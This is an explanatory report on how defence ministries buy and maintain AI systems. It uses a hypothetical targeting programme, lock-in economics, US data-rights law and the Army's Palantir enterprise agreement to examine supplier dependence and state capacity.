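# How Military AI Procurement Creates Dependence on Private Contractors, and What Multi-Year Software Contracts Do to State Capacity

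## How defence ministries buy, maintain and update software and AI

Military procurement is how armed forces and defence ministries acquire goods and services. Ministries designed the process around ships, aircraft and vehicles, which firms build and the forces then keep for decades. It suits software poorly and artificial intelligence (AI) even less. A ministry that buys AI often pays to use the product, usually for several years, while the maker keeps the code and may be the only party able to release new versions.

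Such contracts give armed forces commercial technology that few ministries could build themselves. It is less clear how easily a ministry could leave its supplier, or what happens to its own skills after it has paid a firm to do the work for years. Most of the public evidence on both points comes from the United States.

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin 2026) describes a typical procurement cycle as having six phases. The ministry assesses an operational need, turns it into technical requirements, looks for suppliers and invites bids, chooses among the bids, manages the contract and delivery, and reviews the result. For hardware, the cycle can take decades. Planners conceived the F-35 fighter in the mid-1990s, for example, and the first aircraft arrived in 2011. For software and AI, the phases tend to overlap and repeat.

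### The layers of a military AI system

Suppose an army wants software that combines drone imagery, radar and intercepted signals and recommends targets to an officer, who makes the decision. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) invented a US programme of this kind, "Targeting AI", to test how far existing rules would guide the people running it. Although the officer sees one screen, the army may be paying several firms for quite different things behind it.

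The bottom layer is computing hardware, the processors and storage, which can be in a commercial cloud, the ministry's own data centre or a vehicle. Lugo and Davis assume it is in a vehicle, because a unit under jamming cannot count on a link to the rear. The AI model runs on this hardware. It is a trained program that takes in an image and returns a label such as "probably a rocket launcher". Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training.

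The platform layer joins the ministry's data and connects models and applications to it. It contains an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of things in the data (such as units, targets and threats) and how they relate. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) describes as a tactical AI platform. Users work through applications on top of the platform, such as the map, the target list and the form that sends a recommendation up the chain of command. The contractor's engineers work beside the users to connect new data feeds, adjust the ontology and diagnose faults.

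Some layers should be easier to replace than others. A ministry can change the model and leave the rest alone if the interface between model and platform is open and well documented, but changing the platform disrupts every feed and application attached to it. In January 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, told programme managers to insist on modular interfaces documented well enough for "third-party integration without prime contractor support" (Department of War, 2026). The prime contractor holds the main contract and is responsible for the subcontractors. If one firm sells several layers as a bundle, the ministry may not learn how hard they are to separate until it tries.

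### From requirement to replacement

**Requirement.** Analysts in the imagined army cannot get through all the imagery their drones send back. A sponsor, the organisation that speaks for the users, sets out the need in a draft statement. In the United States, a senior official called the decision authority must then sign a memorandum before planning can start on the software acquisition pathway, the main set of rules for buying military software. *Software Acquisition*, guidance from the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), which trains the Pentagon's procurement staff, describes this procedure. A programme manager then works with a lead engineer and specialists in testing, security and contracting to write the plans on which the contract will rest, including one for intellectual property. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, cites Pentagon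 specialists who said that programmes have most leverage over a contractor's data early on.

**Award.** The contracting staff invite offers, negotiate and sign. Several firms bid for a competed award, while in a sole-source award the ministry deals with only one. A framework contract sets terms in advance with one or more suppliers, and the ministry places orders under it as needs arise. Britain has a £900 million framework for AI decision support with 26 suppliers, according to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS. An enterprise agreement is an umbrella contract through which many parts of a ministry order one firm's products. Such contracts usually have a ceiling, the most that the ministry may spend under them. The ministry doesn't have to spend that much, so a headline figure can far exceed the orders placed. An option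 lets the ministry extend or enlarge the contract on terms already agreed.

The contract also determines what rights the ministry has over the product. If the ministry owns the software, it has the code and may change it or hire anyone else to do so. A licence lets it use a copy within stated limits, and some licences never expire. A subscription gives it access only for a set period. Goussac and Boulanin describe "AI as a service", in which the supplier provides the product with continuous updates, usually through a cloud. The ministry gets the newest version without installing it, and may never hold a copy.

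**Security accreditation.** Before software can run on a US military network, an authorising official has to accept its security risks and grant an Authorization to Operate. *Outpaced*, a 2026 report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found this step slow and duplicative, with the services too seldom reusing each other's approvals. It quotes a former intelligence officer who recalled fixes for known operational faults "sitting on the shelf" until the approval came through. Under the older procedure, developers had to submit a package showing that the modified system still complied before they could make a significant update (FedTech, 2025). The Pentagon has been moving since 2022 towards continuous authorisation, which relies on constant monitoring, and its chief information officer described a wider overhaul in GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*.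 The Army opened its own faster route for vendors in October 2026, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*. Delays in accreditation favour firms that already hold an approval, because they can deliver while a rival with a better product is still completing the paperwork.

**Deployment and updates.** US rules give most application programmes one year, counted from the first commitment of development money, to put a usable release into operation. Government testers check that it performs and that troops can use it, and the programme manager supplies manuals and training. After that, DAU sets a minimum of one new release a year, with security patches in between. At least once a year the sponsor and users also assess whether the software was worth the money. For AI models the Secretary of War wants something far quicker.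 The January 2026 memorandum told the CDAO to arrange with vendors for the latest models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion". (The office has since become the SIO, as Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported in November.)

**Renewal.** As the contract nears its end, the ministry can take up an option, negotiate a new contract with the same firm, or open the work to competition. DAU directs programmes moving onto the software pathway to bring in commercial developers at this point, through open calls for existing products and agreements that avoid much of the standard procurement regulation. Whether a rival bids depends partly on what it can learn about the system it would take over.

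**Replacement.** If the army chooses another supplier, it must extract its data in usable form, reconnect the feeds, rebuild the ontology, test the result, obtain a new security approval and retrain its officers. It will probably run both systems side by side for a while. The switching cost is the total of all this in money, time and lost performance.

### Why a model needs more frequent change than a vehicle

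Goussac and Boulanin point out that acceptance testing developed around machines that give predictable outputs under given conditions. A vehicle that passed its trials in spring, for example, will behave the same way in autumn, apart from wear.

A targeting model can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. It was trained on past images, so if the enemy changes its camouflage, or the fighting moves from open farmland into a snow-covered town, the new images stop resembling the old ones and the error rate rises. Engineers call this drift. CSIS warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use. To correct drift, somebody has to collect and label new examples, retrain the model on them, and test it again, because a model that has improved on one kind of target may have got worse on another. Nobody can test every input, so testers sample conditions and judge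 how well the results apply to conditions they haven't tested.

For contrast, Lugo and Davis apply the same US rules to a second invented programme, a flight-planning tool that calculates fuel-efficient routes from aircraft performance figures, weather and airspace restrictions. Other offices already own and update those data, and the same inputs give the same route, so ordinary version control and regression tests are enough. For Targeting AI, the rules covered testing explicitly, provided that the programme office also found the supplementary AI guidance. They only partly covered the other four areas, which included data rights and upkeep after delivery. No rule set how much drift should trigger retraining, or when a retrained model needed fresh authorisation. An office that does not know to ask for terms on these points will tend to accept the contractor's. The study rests on one analyst's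 application of written policy to imaginary programmes, so it identifies gaps in the rules but does not show how real offices fill them.

Suppliers' release schedules add to the testing work, because under the 30-day target the ministry has to retest as fast as commercial laboratories release new versions. CSIS proposes that Britain require full requalification only for material changes, such as a new architecture or operating environment, and not for routine updates, such as retraining on new data for the same use. That seems sensible, but someone still has to decide which kind each update is, and the supplier will often be the one that knows.

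An army therefore depends on the supplier of an AI model in a different way from a vehicle manufacturer. If it falls out with the manufacturer, it can keep driving the vehicles while the spare parts last. If it falls out with the model supplier, a copy on its own hardware will keep running but lose accuracy as conditions change. An army that only subscribes to the model may be left with no copy.

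### Sustainment, data rights and vendor lock

Sustainment is everything that keeps a system working after delivery, including repairs, spare parts and software updates. GAO distinguishes field-level maintenance, which covers inspection, servicing and simpler repairs, from depot maintenance, which covers major overhauls and rebuilding that need industrial facilities or specially trained staff. The American definition of depot maintenance includes work on software. Maintenance by the government's own workforce is called organic maintenance.

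Organic maintenance is possible only if that workforce has the technical data, meaning the drawings, manuals and specifications, and the legal right to use them. Data rights are the buyer's licence to use, copy and share such data and the contractor's software. A programme has to decide how many of these rights to buy before it knows what will break. GAO found that asking for too much raises the price or deters firms from bidding, while asking for too little causes problems throughout the system's service life. For AI, the buyer must also consider rights to other material, notably the model weights and labelled training data. Lugo and Davis describe how a programme could secure enough rights to field its first version and later find that it lacks the records it needs to retrain the model.

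Vendor lock is a buyer's reliance on one supplier because changing would cost too much, take too long or break the law. GAO uses the term more narrowly, for cases in which missing data or rights force a programme to return to the original manufacturer or prime contractor. It also cites a Pentagon survey of more than 200 programmes in sustainment, in which respondents said that most of their justifications for sole-source contracts were based on inadequate technical data, software or licence rights. Those programmes lack competition today because of purchasing decisions made years earlier.

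### State capacity, reliance and dependence

Debating whether long contracts weaken a ministry is hard without a clear definition of "weaken". In procurement, state capacity divides into five abilities.

| Ability | What the ministry can do | In the targeting example |
|---|---|---|
| To specify | State a need in terms a supplier can build to and a tester can check | Set the error rate it will tolerate for each type of target |
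| To judge | Establish for itself whether a product works and is worth the price | Try the model on images the supplier has never seen |
| To operate | Keep the system in use for as long as it is needed | Run it with the contractor's engineers off site |
| To change | Repair, retrain or extend it, using its own staff or a firm it chooses | Add a sensor feed without waiting for the original supplier |
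| To replace | Move its data, users and work to another system | Bring in a rival platform while operations continue |

British policy already uses much of this vocabulary. The Ministry of Defence wants to be an "intelligent customer" of AI, which CSIS takes to mean being able to specify, evaluate and assure what it buys. The ministry's AI directive also calls for the freedom to "maintain, modify, upgrade and operate the AI". CSIS adds exit and portability terms, which matter for replacement.

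These five abilities can change independently. In November 2025 Britain launched a pilot called the AI Model Arena, which tests suppliers' models against the ministry's own benchmarks. The pilot should help the ministry judge models, but it does not help it alter one it has already bought. A long contract might likewise leave a ministry better at operating a system and worse at replacing it. None of the five abilities requires a ministry to write its own code, because a second contractor can supply much of the skill if the ministry has the rights and the knowledge to hire one.

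Every defence ministry relies on suppliers, for fuel and boots as well as software, and this ordinary reliance is not a sign of weakness. It becomes dependence when no other firm, in-house team or older method could take over lawfully, in the time available and at an affordable cost.

The number of suppliers is a poor guide to whether a ministry depends on a contractor or only relies on one. If all the applications under a framework with dozens of firms ran on one company's platform, the ministry could choose among applications but might have no alternative to the platform. A sole-source contract may involve only reliance if the ministry holds its data in a portable form and has a tested fallback. The answer also varies with how much notice the ministry has before it loses a supplier. An army that uses a contractor's software to find targets in imagery could hold a competition and move the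 work to another firm if it had a year's warning, but with only a week, its analysts would have to go back to reading the imagery themselves, provided enough of them still knew how.

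## What economic theory predicts about lock-in and long contracts

Long before any ministry rented AI, economists had explained how a buyer comes to depend on one supplier, using the cases of printing presses, car bodies, cable television and prisons. Their arguments apply fairly well to software because they concern what happens after a buyer and a seller have each invested in dealing with the other.

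### Hold-up

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, imagined a printer who installs a press for a newspaper publisher and charges $5,500 a day. The printer just breaks even, because running the press costs $1,500 a day and the fixed cost, spread over the life of the machine, is $4,000 a day. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500 a day for the press where it stands. Once the press is installed, the first publisher can cut its payment to just above $3,500, and the printer will still do better by accepting than by changing customers. The $2,000 at risk is an "appropriable quasi-rent", income the printer needed to justify buying the press but doesn't need to keep it running.

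The printer can also take advantage of the publisher. Because a newspaper must come out tomorrow, the printer can ask for more than $5,500 by alleging breakdowns or unusual maintenance costs, which are hard to disprove in court. Even a plainly illegal threat to remove the press may work, because the publisher loses money every day that the case lasts. Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, later called this "hold-up", meaning the use of the other side's dependence to extract better terms once a contract is under way.

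Klein and colleagues argued that hold-up wastes money as well as moving it from one party to the other, because each side takes precautions against it. The publisher pays for standby presses it would not otherwise want, and the printer buys equipment that is less specialised to avoid being trapped.

A long contract is the obvious protection against lock-in, but setting a price that will still be fair when conditions change is much harder than naming a supplier for ten years. The best-known example is a failed contract between General Motors and Fisher Body. In 1919 General Motors wanted Fisher to invest in machines for stamping closed metal car bodies. The machines would have left Fisher dependent on General Motors, so General Motors signed a ten-year contract to buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher. Because that made General Motors dependent on Fisher, the contract also set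 the price at cost plus 17.6 per cent, barred Fisher from charging General Motors more than other carmakers paid, and sent price disputes to arbitration. Then demand for closed cars rose sharply. Fisher got far more output from each unit of capital, but the price formula did not pass the saving on to General Motors, and Fisher refused to put its plants next to General Motors' assembly lines. General Motors, which already held 60 per cent of Fisher's shares, bought the rest in 1926. Economists have since disputed this history, so the case is better used as an illustration than as proof.

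### From an open competition to a single supplier

Holding a proper competition may not protect a ministry from these problems. In 1968 Harold Demsetz proposed letting firms bid for the right to run a natural monopoly, such as a town's electricity supply, which would leave regulators with little to do. Crocker and Masten (1996) trace many of the central ideas in the economics of contracting to the debate that followed. One of the first detailed replies was Oliver Williamson's *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies* (1976), which set out to distinguish the activities in which market arrangements work well from those in which some form of regulation is bound to return. The fullest version of his argument is in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985).

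Suppose six firms bid for a contract. The winner installs specialised equipment, trains its people and learns how the customer works. When the contract comes up for renewal, the five losers have done none of this and can no longer compete on equal terms. Williamson called this change from many bidders to one supplier facing one buyer the "fundamental transformation". It does not happen with standard goods such as boots, where a firm that has supplied a ministry for ten years must still match its rivals' prices to keep the work.

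The know-how of the supplier's staff matters as much as the equipment. Experienced workers know the quirks of particular machines, have found shortcuts that suit one site, and share a working language with each other and with the customer. An engineer on a targeting system, for example, may know why a certain radar feed drops out in bad weather. A rival could try to hire that engineer, but Williamson conjectured that it would have to offer more, because employees trust informal promises about jobs and promotion from an employer they know.

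Richard Posner, another advocate of bidding, wanted short contracts that required the outgoing firm to sell its plant to its successor at original cost less depreciation. Williamson thought this would fail in practice because the outgoing firm could inflate the recorded cost and the parties could dispute the depreciation. A Los Angeles ordinance on utility franchises illustrates the detail involved. It let the city buy the plant when a franchise expired, excluded any payment for goodwill or earning power, and provided for three arbitrators, with a judge to appoint one if a party failed to. Code is easier to copy than a cable network, but someone still has to decide what the connectors, the ontology and the labelled data are worth and whether the firm must hand them over.

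Long contracts avoid frequent transfers but bring other difficulties. If bidders offer different mixtures of price and quality for an uncertain future, the lowest price is a poor basis for choosing between them. The winner can meet the contract's literal terms while neglecting its purpose. The agency is reluctant to admit it chose badly, so it tends to negotiate a compromise rather than dismiss the firm. Williamson cited defence contracting as evidence that winners often get terms renegotiated in their favour despite penalty clauses. He expected skill in dealing with officials to matter more as renegotiation became routine.

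These problems are not inevitable. London Underground invited bids for a thirty-year contract to run and renew its electricity network. *Competitive Bidding for a Long-term Electricity Distribution Contract* reports that the bidding was feasible and advantageous, with none of the troubles that Williamson had described in the award of a cable television franchise in Oakland, California. One possible reason is that engineers can say fairly well what a power cable should do in twenty years' time, whereas a ministry buying an AI platform can't say what the platform should do in the contract's third year.

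### The price an incumbent can charge

In the simplest model in *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer 2006), a survey of research on switching costs, two identical firms compete for one buyer over two periods. Serving the buyer in the second period costs either firm *c*₂, and changing firms costs the buyer *s*. The rival offers to supply at *c*₂, so the incumbent can charge just under *c*₂ + *s* and keep the customer.

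A ministry would usually meet this as an annual fee. Suppose that a rival would supply an equivalent platform for 80 million a year, that moving to it would cost 150 million once, and that the ministry will need the service for five more years. Leaving costs 5 × 80 + 150 = 550 million in all. Staying costs five times the incumbent's fee, so the ministry does better to stay as long as the fee is below 110 million. Ignoring discounting (the lower value of money paid later), the rule is:

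highest fee = rival's fee + switching cost ÷ years remaining

Now suppose that the ministry employs a team of its own engineers for 10 million a year. They document the data feeds, keep an exportable copy of the ontology and rehearse a migration, which cuts the switching cost to 50 million. The highest fee falls to 80 + 50/5 = 90 million. Including the team's cost, the ministry pays 100 million a year instead of 110 million. It saves this 10 million even if it never changes supplier, as long as the incumbent believes it could.

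The result depends heavily on the number of years remaining.

| Years remaining | Highest fee without the team | Highest fee with the team | Fee plus cost of the team | Net gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 155 | 105 | 115 | 40 |
| 5 | 110 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 95 | 85 | 95 | 0 |

*All amounts in millions.*

When the ministry has only two years left to recover the 150 million cost of switching, the incumbent can charge almost double the rival's fee. With ten years left, the ministry can spread that cost over more years, and the team, whose salaries recur every year, only breaks even.

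The formula gives only an upper limit on the fee. If the incumbent's own costs are also 80 million a year and the two sides settle halfway between those costs and the limit, the fee is 95 million without the team and 85 million with it. The 10 million saved then only covers the cost of the team. The net gain of 10 million a year therefore assumes that the incumbent charges the maximum.

Farrell and Klemperer note that a seller can exploit a captive buyer just as well through low quality as through a higher price. An incumbent software supplier could keep its fee at 80 million but move its best engineers to another customer's account, which the ministry would find harder to detect than a higher invoice.

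Besides building a team, buyers can switch suppliers once, at a loss, so that two firms know their business from then on, as Farrell and Klemperer describe. A buyer can also commit to ignoring switching costs when it compares bids. In the example, the incumbent would then have to bid 80 million or lose the work. The risk is that the incumbent loses and the ministry pays 150 million to move to a supplier that is no cheaper.

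### Control over what the contract leaves out

The discussion so far has assumed that the ministry knows what it is buying. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) asked what a government should do itself when it cannot fully describe the service in advance. Their answer depends on who holds residual control rights, the authority to decide whatever the contract does not settle. A contractor that runs a prison can hire cheaper guards if the contract does not cover guards, while a public manager would first need the government's permission.

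In the model, the manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into raising quality. The first saves *c*(*e*) but lowers quality by *b*(*e*). The second improves quality by *β*(*i*), after its own costs. Society does best if each kind of effort continues until the last unit returns exactly what it costs:

*c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*) = 1 and *β*′(*i*) = 1

A contractor keeps the whole saving from cutting costs and bears none of the damage to quality, so it cuts too far, to the point where *c*′(*e*) = 1. It has to negotiate a new price with the government to earn anything from better quality. Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split the gain equally, so the contractor invests too little in quality, stopping where ½*β*′(*i*) = 1. A public manager needs permission for both kinds of change, and the government can replace the manager and keep part of the benefit of any idea.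 Public managers therefore have weak incentives to cut costs or improve quality.

Contractors in this model are always cheaper, but their quality may be better or worse. The government should keep a service in-house if the harm from cost-cutting would nearly cancel out the savings, and if either quality improvements matter little or its own staff are about as motivated as a contractor's. It should contract out if that harm is small or the contract can prevent it. Competition after the award generally strengthens the case for contracting out, although the formal model omits it.

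Hart and colleagues argued that private firms should produce weapons, because innovation matters a great deal and a government can specify in a contract how a weapon must perform. They argued that the government should run foreign policy and the armed forces itself. Nobody could have written a foreign policy contract that provided for the end of the Soviet Union, and a private foreign ministry could charge the government for every change in policy.

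A military AI platform has features of both weapons procurement and foreign policy. The ministry can specify an error rate on a set of test images much as it specifies the range of a missile. Deciding what the software should do after the enemy changes its methods, or the government changes its rules on the use of force, is closer to foreign policy. The contract will not cover most of these decisions, so whoever is able and entitled to alter the system will make them. In a footnote, Hart and colleagues observe that the right to use a facility for a period may matter more than who owns the building. Similarly, a ministry may own the servers but have no say over the next software release.

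The model would also support a mixed arrangement, in which a firm builds the product and the ministry keeps control of the parts it expects to change, if it can separate those parts from the rest at a tolerable cost.

### How long a contract should run

A supplier will not spend heavily on one customer's particular needs without some assurance of recovering the money. Hart and colleagues assume that a private provider needs a long contract for this reason. But the argument applies only to investment that would lose its value with another customer. Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, restated the general rule that simple contracts work well enough for generic assets, but doing the work in-house becomes more advantageous as the two sides come to depend on each other. In a formal model by Ellingsen and Miettinen (2025), a buyer facing large sunk costs gives an independent supplier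 a "master supply agreement" if the asset is not very specific to their relationship. If it is highly specific, the buyer owns the asset and employs the supplier.

Much of a commercial AI product is generic in this sense, because the firm sells the same code to banks and hospitals. The firm needs protection only for the work it does solely for the ministry, such as building connectors to classified feeds. If it can recover its spending on that work in three years, a ten-year contract needs some other justification.

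Long contracts also fix the price. Suppose the ministry with the 150 million switching cost needs the platform for ten years. Under one ten-year contract, the incumbent can charge at most 95 million a year, or 950 million in total. Under two five-year contracts, it can charge 110 million a year, or 1,100 million in total, if no supplier is willing to bid below its own costs. The total is 150 million higher because the incumbent can add the switching cost to its price each time the contract is negotiated.

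But a long contract also shuts out better offers. Suppose that after five years a rival's fee falls from 80 million to 50 million. The second five-year contract then costs at most 80 million a year, so the two short contracts together cost at most 950 million, which is the cost of the long one. If the rival's fee falls further, the short contracts are cheaper. This seems a strong argument for shorter terms when buying AI models, because their price and quality change so fast. A long contract could include a clause tying the fee to the market, but the Fisher Body contract had such a clause, which suggests that one may not be enough.

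The ministry's staff may also lose skills while the supplier does the work, so the contract itself can raise the switching cost. If ten years without practice raised that cost from 150 million to 250 million, the highest fee on a following five-year contract would be 130 million instead of 110 million. The switching cost could instead fall, even under a long contract, if ministry staff worked beside the supplier's engineers and learned from them.

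*Contestable Licensing* (Neeman and Orosel, 2004) makes a more radical proposal to replace the fixed term with an exclusive licence that a firm holds only until another firm offers to pay more for it. It shows that this can produce efficient results even where the regulator can see quality but could not prove it to a court. Much military software fits this description, since officers can tell that a tool is bad without being able to demonstrate a breach of contract. The scheme would still need a cheap way to transfer the work between firms, which dependent ministries lack.

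### What might restrain the supplier

One reply is that lock-in does not raise the buyer's total cost. Firms know that the winner will later be able to charge *s* above cost, so they compete by bidding *s* below cost at the start. In the two-period model of Farrell and Klemperer, the buyer pays *c*₁ − *s* and then *c*₂ + *s*, for a total of *c*₁ + *c*₂, the same as if switching were free. This holds even if the buyer doesn't foresee the price increase, because the bidders foresee it and lower their initial bids.

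The reasoning is sound, so a high renewal price does not by itself prove that the ministry made a bad bargain. But the early discount depends on several conditions. Farrell and Klemperer note that a firm short of cash cannot offer a deep enough discount, and that firms may spend their expected profits on marketing rather than on lower prices. In the models they survey, competition among three or more firms returns these profits to the buyer in advance, while two firms keep some of them. Williamson added that a firm takes a risk by bidding low to win the contract, because the buyer's later terms may wipe out its advantage. The firm also cannot simply borrow against its future bargaining power. Hart and colleagues explain that it could renegotiate with the bank too, by threatening not to collect from the government, so the bank will refuse the loan. A ministry should probably count on lower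 prices later only to the extent that it can see the discount now.

Reputation can also restrain a supplier. Klein and colleagues reasoned that a supplier will not cheat if it would lose more in future profit than it could gain immediately. In the example, it could gain up to 150 million. A firm that expects to earn 20 million a year for ten years from the ministry's other programmes has 200 million to lose, so it should hold back. The restraint weakens as the relationship nears its end, although a firm with a valuable reputation still risks losing other customers. It also depends on the ministry being able to take its business away, which the supplier has little reason to fear if the other programmes run on the same platform.

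Finally, a state can hold up its supplier. A firm that has built classified connectors for one ministry is in the printer's position, and the ministry can demand a lower price or extra work after the firm has spent the money. The state also has powers that no newspaper publisher has, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. Klein and colleagues noted that governments that behave opportunistically discourage private investment. Suppliers who expect such treatment will ask for higher prices or longer commitments, or put less work into what only the ministry can use. A ministry that wants short contracts and freedom to leave therefore has some interest in a reputation for fair dealing. Mutual dependence may discourage both sides from opportunism, since each could hurt the other. It may equally lead to costly disputes over every change to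 the contract, as Williamson expected.

### How large the effects are

None of this theory gives the size of the effects. Farrell and Klemperer found far fewer empirical studies of switching costs than theoretical ones, and only a handful that tried to measure the costs directly. The estimates they collected range from about 4 per cent of the value of a Norwegian bank loan to more than the price of a packet of American breakfast cereal. The study closest to defence is Shane Greenstein's, of the mainframe computers that US federal agencies bought in the 1970s. After accounting for other reasons an agency and a vendor might suit each other, Greenstein still found that agencies tended to return to their existing vendor, which is a sign of switching costs but not a measure of their size.

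Statistical studies of government contracts have since measured some effects of competition and of the buyer's skill, but most of the figures a ministry would need for its own case are missing. The 150 million switching cost in the example is invented, and the advice depends on it. If moving to the rival cost 30 million, the incumbent could charge at most 86 million a year over five years. A team costing 10 million a year would then lose the ministry money even if it made switching free.

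## What the contracts and laws give the ministry

How much a supplier can charge depends partly on what its customer may legally do without the supplier's help. In the United States, public law sets the customer's default rights, and each contract can expand or narrow them.

### How the source of the money sets the licence

The Pentagon often has a licence to use the designs and code that firms deliver, but doesn't own them. Garcia, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, took this point from an older GAO report on weapon software. GAO's auditors also found partial and unclear licences.

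The standard licence depends on who paid for the development. GAO explains that the Pentagon gets unlimited rights to what firms develop entirely with public money, and narrower rights to what they develop at their own expense. The Pentagon's procurement regulation, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), has four main licences.

| Licence | Who paid for the development | What the government may do | Whether a rival firm may use the material |
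|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | The government | Use, change, copy and release it for any purpose | Yes, even in its own commercial products |
| Government-purpose rights | Both | Anything inside government, and share it outside for government work | Yes, to bid for government work or carry it out |
| Limited rights (technical data) | The firm | Use it inside government, but not to manufacture the item | Rarely without the owner's consent, though emergency repair is an exception |
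| Restricted rights (non-commercial software) | The firm | Run it on one computer at a time, keep backups and modify it | Only for narrow tasks such as correcting faults |

An army with government-purpose rights to a gearbox design can send the drawings to other firms and ask for bids. If it has only limited rights, it generally needs the owner's permission to do so. Government-purpose rights become unlimited after five years, unless the parties agree on another period.

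DFARS applies the funding test to each separable component. A contractor can therefore take public money for most of a system, pay for one essential part itself, and keep the data on that part from rivals. A licence is also of little use without the material it covers. Programme offices have to order drawings and manuals through a list of deliverables in the contract, and an office that left something off the list may have a right to data it never received.

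The ministry and the contractor can also negotiate their own licence. GAO describes one that the Navy negotiated when it bought its last F/A-18 fighters. The licence divides the data into three groups. The Navy may share the first freely. If work using the second group involves a new part or a critical safety item, the manufacturer gets the first chance to do it, and the Navy may send the data to another firm if the manufacturer declines. The third group is 20 system specifications, which a few officials may view on request.

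### The maintenance right and its exception

Congress gave the department unlimited rights to the data necessary for operation, maintenance, installation and training, regardless of who paid for development. The exception is "detailed manufacturing or process data", which DFARS defines as the steps, sequences and conditions a manufacturer uses to make an item or carry out a process.

A depot that restores the worn protective coating on an aircraft panel needs to know the chemical treatment, the temperature and the curing time. The manufacturer follows the same steps to coat a new panel, so the contractor can argue that these maintenance instructions fall under the exception. The Pentagon's intellectual property specialists told GAO that maintenance quite often requires data of this kind. GAO asked Congress to clarify how the Pentagon and its contractors should treat data used for both maintenance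 and manufacturing, and right-to-repair bills have since taken up the wider problem.

Contractors reasonably worry that data detailed enough to restore a part may be detailed enough to make one. A firm that paid to develop the process would then be helping a competitor sell copies. But the contractors' reading removes much of the right in the depots, where an overhaul often resembles manufacture. Under the law, the contractor must justify a restriction in writing, and the department can challenge it. Programme officials told GAO that correcting missing or wrongly marked data can take months or years.

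The maintenance right is less useful for software. US law counts manuals and other documentation as technical data but excludes the software itself. An army could use the right to claim the maintenance manual for a targeting platform, but not the source code it would need to fix a fault.

### Why commercial software comes on the seller's terms

The Pentagon buys many AI platforms as commercial products, which the four standard licences do not normally cover. Under DFARS, it accepts the licence the seller customarily offers the public, unless the terms conflict with federal law or do not meet users' needs. Officials generally cannot require a seller to give up further rights, but they can pay for more if the seller agrees.

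The reasoning is that taxpayers did not pay to develop the product. If a firm spent a billion dollars on software for banks and hospitals, the Army can use it for a small fraction of that sum. Few firms would sell to the government on those terms if every sale meant handing over the code.

Some customary terms in commercial licences cannot be used in government contracts. For example, a licence may require the customer to cover the seller's legal costs without limit, but a US official cannot lawfully promise money that Congress has not provided.

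Rights to work done on top of the product are harder to determine. Suppose a contractor's engineers and Army staff spend two years building connectors to classified feeds and defining an ontology. Public money paid for that work, which suggests the government has broad rights to it. But the contractor may argue that the connectors are part of its commercial product, or that the ontology has no use outside its platform. The answer depends on how the contract describes the work. An army that wants to leave the platform needs these rights far more than it needs rights to the vendor's core code.

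Congress has tried to make the department consider its data needs early. Two of the laws that GAO lists apply to major weapon systems. One directs programme managers to assess the systems' long-term data needs, and the other directs the department to negotiate a price for technical data before it chooses the contractor. An office could easily order a software subscription under an existing agreement without taking either step.

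### The Army's agreement with Palantir

The best-known American example of such an agreement is with Palantir, the company that makes the Maven Smart System. On 31 July 2025 the U.S. Army (2025) announced an enterprise agreement that merged 75 contracts into one. Palantir was the prime contractor on 15 of them and a subcontractor on the other 60, according to Danielle Moyer, a senior Army contracting official, in Breaking Defense's *Army consolidates dozens of Palantir software contracts into one deal* (2025). Other parts of the Pentagon can also order under the agreement.

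The Army's statements and the award record on HigherGov (2025), a database of federal contracts, disclose some of the terms.

| Term | Public | Missing from these sources |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | $10 billion in total, $1 billion for any one order | |
| Duration | Orders until 31 July 2035 | |
| Guaranteed minimum | One exists | The amount |
| Prices | Fixed, with discounts for volume and separate unit prices for products and services | The prices, the size of the discounts and any yearly increases |
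| Data rights | The Army expects them to be "consistent" | The text of the licence |
| Review | Every 18 to 24 months | The standard the Army will apply |
| Leaving | The Army can stop ordering once it has met the minimum | Any duty on Palantir to help move data to a successor |

The first review falls due between January and July 2027.

### Why a ceiling is not spending

The Army described the $10 billion as a maximum that it had no commitment to spend. In the agreement's first five months, to the end of December 2025, orders came to $414.1 million, or 4 per cent of the maximum, according to Federal Compass' *Consolidated Enterprise Agreement for Palantir USG Inc's Commercial Solutions*. One order for Maven, at $252.5 million, made up about three-fifths of that total. The smallest order was for $86,000. The services have placed more orders since.

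Contract news may report four different figures for the same purchase. The ceiling limits the total value of all orders. Each order has its own maximum value, which often includes optional later years. An obligation is the amount the government has legally committed to pay, and a payment is money that has left the Treasury. The government is committed to the guaranteed minimum from the start, and beyond that it owes only what it obligates.

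The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit funds that Congress has not appropriated, and subscriptions usually come out of operating funds, which officials can commit only during one fiscal year. A five-year subscription is therefore normally one firm year followed by four one-year options, and the Army decides each year whether to continue. Under a true multiyear contract, which Congress approves mainly for ships, aircraft and munitions, the government may owe a cancellation charge if it stops early.

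The government can also end a contract for its own convenience, without showing that the supplier did anything wrong. Under the usual terms for commercial purchases, it pays for the share of the work already done and the supplier's reasonable costs of stopping, but not the profit the supplier expected on the rest.

Moyer said that if a better deal or another competitor appeared, the Army could leave "without any repercussions". She seems to be legally right, provided the Army has met the minimum. The agreement sets prices in advance but, unlike an ordinary ten-year contract, leaves the Army free to accept better offers. The value of that freedom depends on terms that are not public, such as whether the unit prices hold for the whole decade and cover products Palantir has not yet released.

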